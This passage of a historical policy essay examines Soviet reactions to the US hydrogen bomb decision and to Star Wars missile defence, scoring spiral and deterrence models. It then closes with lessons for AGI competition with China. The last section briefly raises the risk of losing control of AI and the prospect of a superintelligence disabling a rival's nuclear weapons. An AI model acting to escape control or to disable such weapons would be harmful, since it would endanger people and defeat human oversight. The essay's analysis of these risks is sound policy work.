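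On 31 January 1950, Truman announced only that he had told the commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. A secret order for an all-out effort followed in March. In between, Washington absorbed the news that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, had confessed to spying for Moscow. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) concludes that the Fuchs case definitely influenced the March order, whatever its effect on the January one.

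### What Soviet leaders did

Soviet interest in the hydrogen bomb began with reports about the American one. In October 1945, a British newspaper reported that the physicist Marcus Oliphant thought a bomb a hundred times more powerful than those dropped on Japan was possible. In *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996), German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons physicist who later worked through the archives, writes that the news unnerved the heads of the Soviet atomic project. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, sent a physicist to ask Niels Bohr about it. Bohr was dismissive. The project's heads were not fully convinced, but they kept their main effort on the atomic bomb and had a small team study the theory of the larger one from 1946.

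In March 1948, Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of an American design. Stalin and Beria took it as direct evidence that the United States might be making major advances, and that June the government ordered a feasibility study, recruiting Andrei Sakharov among other physicists. The historian Gennady Gorelik writes in Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* that Soviet leaders saw the papers as proof of an intensive American effort. There was no such effort. Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946, and York notes that American work on the Super had never had a very high priority. Fuchs's later confession alarmed Washington as well.

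By mid-1949, Soviet scientists had recommendations ready for a larger programme. Goncharov found in *The Race Accelerates* (1996) that top officials put off any new decision about the hydrogen bomb until the day of Truman's announcement. Within four days of the announcement, a high-level committee discussed the bomb. On 26 February, the Council of Ministers ordered the construction of a one-megaton weapon, equivalent to a million tons of TNT. The first test of a model was due in 1952.

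This corrects Bundy, who wrote before the archives opened that there was no evidence of Soviet hesitation. But the documents show the order of events more clearly than the reasons for it. Soviet leaders gave the atomic bomb priority until August 1949, so they had little time to act on the hydrogen bomb before Truman did. The weapons laboratory had also ordered more theorists onto the hydrogen bomb project in December. Truman's announcement probably hastened a decision that was already likely.

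The tests did not come in the order that advocates on either side had feared. The American dates below come from *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (Goncharov, 1997).

| Date | Country | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May 1951 | United States | George | First small fusion reaction |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons, from a device too unwieldy to use as a weapon |
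| 16 November 1952 | United States | King | Half a megaton, from fission alone |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Layer Cake | 0.4 megatons, from a bomb an aircraft could carry |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons, from a design that could become a usable bomb |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | Over a megaton, from a design like Mike's, dropped from an aircraft |

The Soviet Union was three years behind the United States when corresponding hydrogen bomb designs are compared, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) points out. People who put the gap at less than a year are comparing Mike with the Layer Cake, which could not be scaled up in the same way. The three-year lead did not let the United States impose its will on the Soviet Union, which already had atomic bombs.

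American tests also affected Soviet work. A month after Mike, Beria told his scientists to "marshal every effort" on their own bomb. After Bravo, according to Goncharov, they knew that an effective design existed and that neither of their own designs could match it. Within about two months they found the missing idea, which was to compress the fusion fuel with radiation from an atomic bomb. Gorelik doubts this explanation because he knows of no evidence that anyone on the Soviet project had realised how powerful Bravo was.

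### A trick or a folly

Sakharov, who later became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize, thought American restraint would have failed because Soviet leaders would have seen any renunciation, temporary or permanent, as either a clever trick or stupidity. EncycloSearch, a reference site, quotes him as predicting that they would "avoid the trap and immediately take advantage of the enemy's stupidity".

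This is the best testimony for the deterrence model in either case, because it comes from someone who worked on the bomb and had no wish to flatter Stalin's government. But in 1949 Sakharov was a young physicist, far from the meetings where Stalin and Beria decided such things, and he was judging a choice that Soviet leaders never faced. His motives were also closer to those of a security seeker. In the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he recalls an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable", a feeling Stalin could have exploited for different ends.

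York accepted that the Soviet Union might have gone ahead alone, and asked how much the United States would have lost. He considered two scenarios in which the Americans held back on the Super but kept improving their atomic bombs. In the one he thought more likely, Soviet scientists would have had no evidence from a Mike test that a much better design existed. They would not have tested a true hydrogen bomb until 1957 or 1958, after the Americans had responded to the Layer Cake with a crash programme and tested their own.

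In the worst case York found plausible, the Soviet test would still have come in November 1955. The Americans, starting in August 1953 with better computers and more experience, would have matched it between September 1955 and April 1956. They would have been at most about five months behind, with far more atomic bombs than the Soviets and the King bomb for any target that needed a very large explosion.

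The Soviet archives support York's estimate of the risk better than his estimate of the delay. In January 1949 Sakharov had suggested using one atomic bomb to compress a Layer Cake, and Soviet physicists were looking for ways to do it in 1952, before the American Mike test. They might have kept looking without an American explosion, but York's worst case already allows for that.

York and the Joint Chiefs disagreed mainly about S, the payoff for holding back while the rival races. In the earlier assurance game, R = 4, T = 3 and P = 2. If S is very low, as the word "intolerable" implies, say −6, the United States needs trust of at least 0.89 to hold back. If the atomic stockpile raises S to 1.5, the required trust falls to 0.33. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how York and the Joint Chiefs could share a low opinion of Stalin and still give opposite advice.

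Bundy found York's argument technically persuasive but politically naive. A president who held back and then had to explain a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered severe political damage, so S was worse for Truman than for the country. Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but objected that nobody offered him a third, a ban on thermonuclear tests that grew out of the Fermi and Rabi proposal. Under the ban, both sides could have continued their theoretical work and watched for each other's explosions with the methods that had detected the Soviet test of 1949.

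Sakharov's judgement does not rule out a test ban, because he was describing a unilateral concession, which a rival can exploit without giving anything in return. The Soviet Union could have exploited a ban only by testing, and the United States would then have resumed its own work. Stalin might still have refused a ban, as he had refused the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and Bundy does not claim otherwise. But the United States would have lost little by proposing one. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, pressed Secretary of State Dean Acheson to prevent the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952. By then the programme was too hard to stop, and the suggestion never reached Truman.

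### The fear of a shield

On 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars, a research programme for stopping Soviet missiles with lasers and other new weapons, many of them in space. Reagan presented it as protection and did not say that it would let the United States dominate anyone. But Fearon thinks a nearly perfect defence is one of the two ways a state could escape nuclear vulnerability, so Soviet leaders could infer for themselves that SDI would make American dominance possible.

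Most of the literature on SDI relies on American sources, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) instead draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

Soviet leaders feared that a missile shield would help the United States strike first. Suppose the shield stops 80 per cent of warheads. If the Soviet Union launches 1,000 warheads, 200 get through. If an American first strike has already destroyed 900 of them, only 20 get through. So even a shield that was useless against an all-out attack could frighten Moscow. New American missiles in Europe, which could hit Soviet targets with very little warning, added to this fear. American intelligence analysts thought Moscow reasoned the same way about its own missile defences.

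Yet the speech itself had little effect on Soviet weapons policy. Moscow denounced it at once and in August proposed a treaty against space weapons, but the proposal continued an older campaign. The commission that ran the Soviet defence industry held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig could not link the subject of any of them to SDI. He thinks Soviet officials did not yet appreciate the scale of the programme, which Washington formally established only in 1984.

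### From matching the shield to beating it

In July 1985, the Soviet leadership approved two large research programmes. D-20 covered ground-based defences, and SK-1000 covered space-based weapons and ways to attack satellites. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a layered defence of its own. This was partly a spiral, but most of the projects were older than SDI, and SK-1000 included nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite, even the Mir space station.

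Soviet experts did not expect prototypes of laser or other beam weapons before about 2000. The programmes went ahead anyway, largely because the defence industry saw a chance to secure money, and the officials who worried about an arms race in space had no alternative to offer. American technology companies later used China in much the same way.

Skif, a planned Soviet laser weapon for attacking satellites, shows how quickly priorities changed. In 1985, the government brought forward its first flight, although the craft would carry no working weapon. By early 1987, officials feared that the flight would embarrass them in arms talks and cancelled most of its experiments. The Politburo allowed the May launch only at the last moment. A software error then kept the craft from reaching orbit, which probably spared Moscow a diplomatic setback. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

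Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was finding cheaper responses. In October 1986, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures, and in mid-1987 it had two detailed plans. One would make missiles harder to stop, for example by shortening the time their engines burned, spinning them so that a laser could not heat one spot, and adding decoys. The other would attack the American satellites directly. Soviet officials put the cost of the anti-satellite plan at about 5 per cent of D-20's and less than 1 per cent of SK-1000's. The second comparison overstates the saving, since SK-1000's cost included Mir and the Soviet space shuttle, but the saving was still large.

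Moscow never put the missile measures into service. It kept them as insurance in case arms talks failed or the United States abandoned the treaty limiting missile defences. Some of the research continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. A gliding warhead that designers had proposed to evade the American shield was flight-tested in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to newer American defences.

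### Did Star Wars force concessions?

Supporters of firmness argue instead that SDI confronted Moscow with a technological race it could not afford, so Moscow made concessions and eventually accepted defeat. Podvig cites Peter Schweizer, Andrew Busch and Grover Norquist as holding this view. In the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, takes the milder view that SDI played some role in ending the Cold War.

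They can point to the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States limited SDI. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew the offer. In December 1987, the two leaders still signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, and it placed no limits on SDI.

Podvig replies that Moscow already wanted cuts and saw SDI as an obstacle to them. When the Soviet Union agreed in late 1984 to return to arms talks, it had not significantly changed its positions since 1983. Its internal estimates did not specifically account for SDI until about 1985. He finds no sign that the programme added much to Soviet military spending. Shifting money to civilian needs became prominent in internal discussions only around 1988, after the main decisions about SDI.

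The timing supports Podvig's account. Moscow dropped its objections in 1987, once it had confidence in its countermeasures. If fear of SDI had forced concessions, Moscow should have dropped them in 1985 or 1986, when it was most worried. However, Kataev's papers reveal more about the defence industry than about Gorbachev's thinking, and they can't rule out that the prospect of another expensive race made him more eager for a deal. Even on Podvig's account, American firmness did not prevent the treaty, though it may have delayed it by a year.

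### How the models score

The table compares the Soviet reactions with the predictions set out earlier for China.

| American move | Soviet reaction | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb: secret claim that coming second would be intolerable (1949) | None that can be traced to it | Untested | Untested |
| Hydrogen bomb: public order to continue (1950) | Decision to build within a month | Good fit, though Moscow might have built it anyway | Poor fit, since firmness brought no restraint |
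| Hydrogen bomb: successful tests (1952 and 1954) | Greater effort and a comparable bomb by 1955 | Good fit, with the same doubt | Poor fit |
| Missile defence: Reagan's speech (1983) | Protests, but no new weapons programme that year | Weak fit | Poor fit, since Moscow conceded nothing |
| Missile defence: research programme (1984–86) | A matching programme built mostly from old projects, and an offer of cuts in return for limits | Partial fit | Partial fit |
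| Missile defence: no working shield by 1987 | Cheaper countermeasures and a treaty | Partial fit, since Moscow became easier to deal with as its fear fell | Fits only if pressure produced the treaty |

The spiral model fits the Soviet response to American firmness better than the deterrence model does. But neither case tests the deterrence model's main warning, which is about the danger of restraint, because the United States did not hold back in either. The only evidence on that point is Sakharov's opinion. Moscow also responded more to programmes and tests than to words. Reagan's speech led to little until the programme was funded, and Oliphant's remark in 1945 led to some questions for Bohr and a small theory group.

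The missile defence dispute became much less intense once Soviet planners worked out that they could cope with American missile defences. Neither model predicts this outcome, because Washington had not reassured Moscow, nor had the expectation of losing made Moscow give in.

### Where the comparison with AGI breaks down

In 1950, President Truman could decide whether the United States would build a hydrogen bomb, and Beria could wait for his decision. Private companies are building AGI, for customers and investors as well as for the state, so Beijing may never get a signal as clear as Truman's announcement, and an American president who wanted to hold back would have to restrain several competing firms.

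A country that held back from AGI would also give up more, because it might lose medicines and economic growth as well as a weapon. The General Advisory Committee wanted the public to know that the Super had "no known or foreseen nonmilitary applications". Military and civilian AI also look alike, whereas the Mike test could only have been a step towards a bomb. SK-1000, which mixed weapons with ordinary satellites, is a closer match for AI.

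The Fermi and Rabi pledge depended on other countries being able to detect an explosion. A company can train and test an AI system indoors, and a government could use one for research without announcing it. Limits on very large data centres would be easier to check, but might not cover a breakthrough that needed less computing power. Secrecy can also help a country keep its lead. Soviet physicists may have learned from the Mike and Bravo tests that a better design existed, and a company that releases a powerful model reveals much more to its rivals.

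The difference between AI and the hydrogen bomb that most favours restraint is that rivals share the risk of losing control of AI. Truman and Stalin faced no such risk, because a hydrogen bomb has no goals. But that risk is harder to prove to a doubtful government than the bomb's destructive power was, since physicists in 1949 could calculate how large an area it would destroy.

When both Cold War cases began, the two countries could also already devastate each other or soon would be able to. York could tolerate second place because the United States had atomic bombs, and Soviet planners could tolerate it because their missiles would still get through American defences. Neither case shows how a government behaves if it expects a rival's superintelligence to disable its nuclear weapons.
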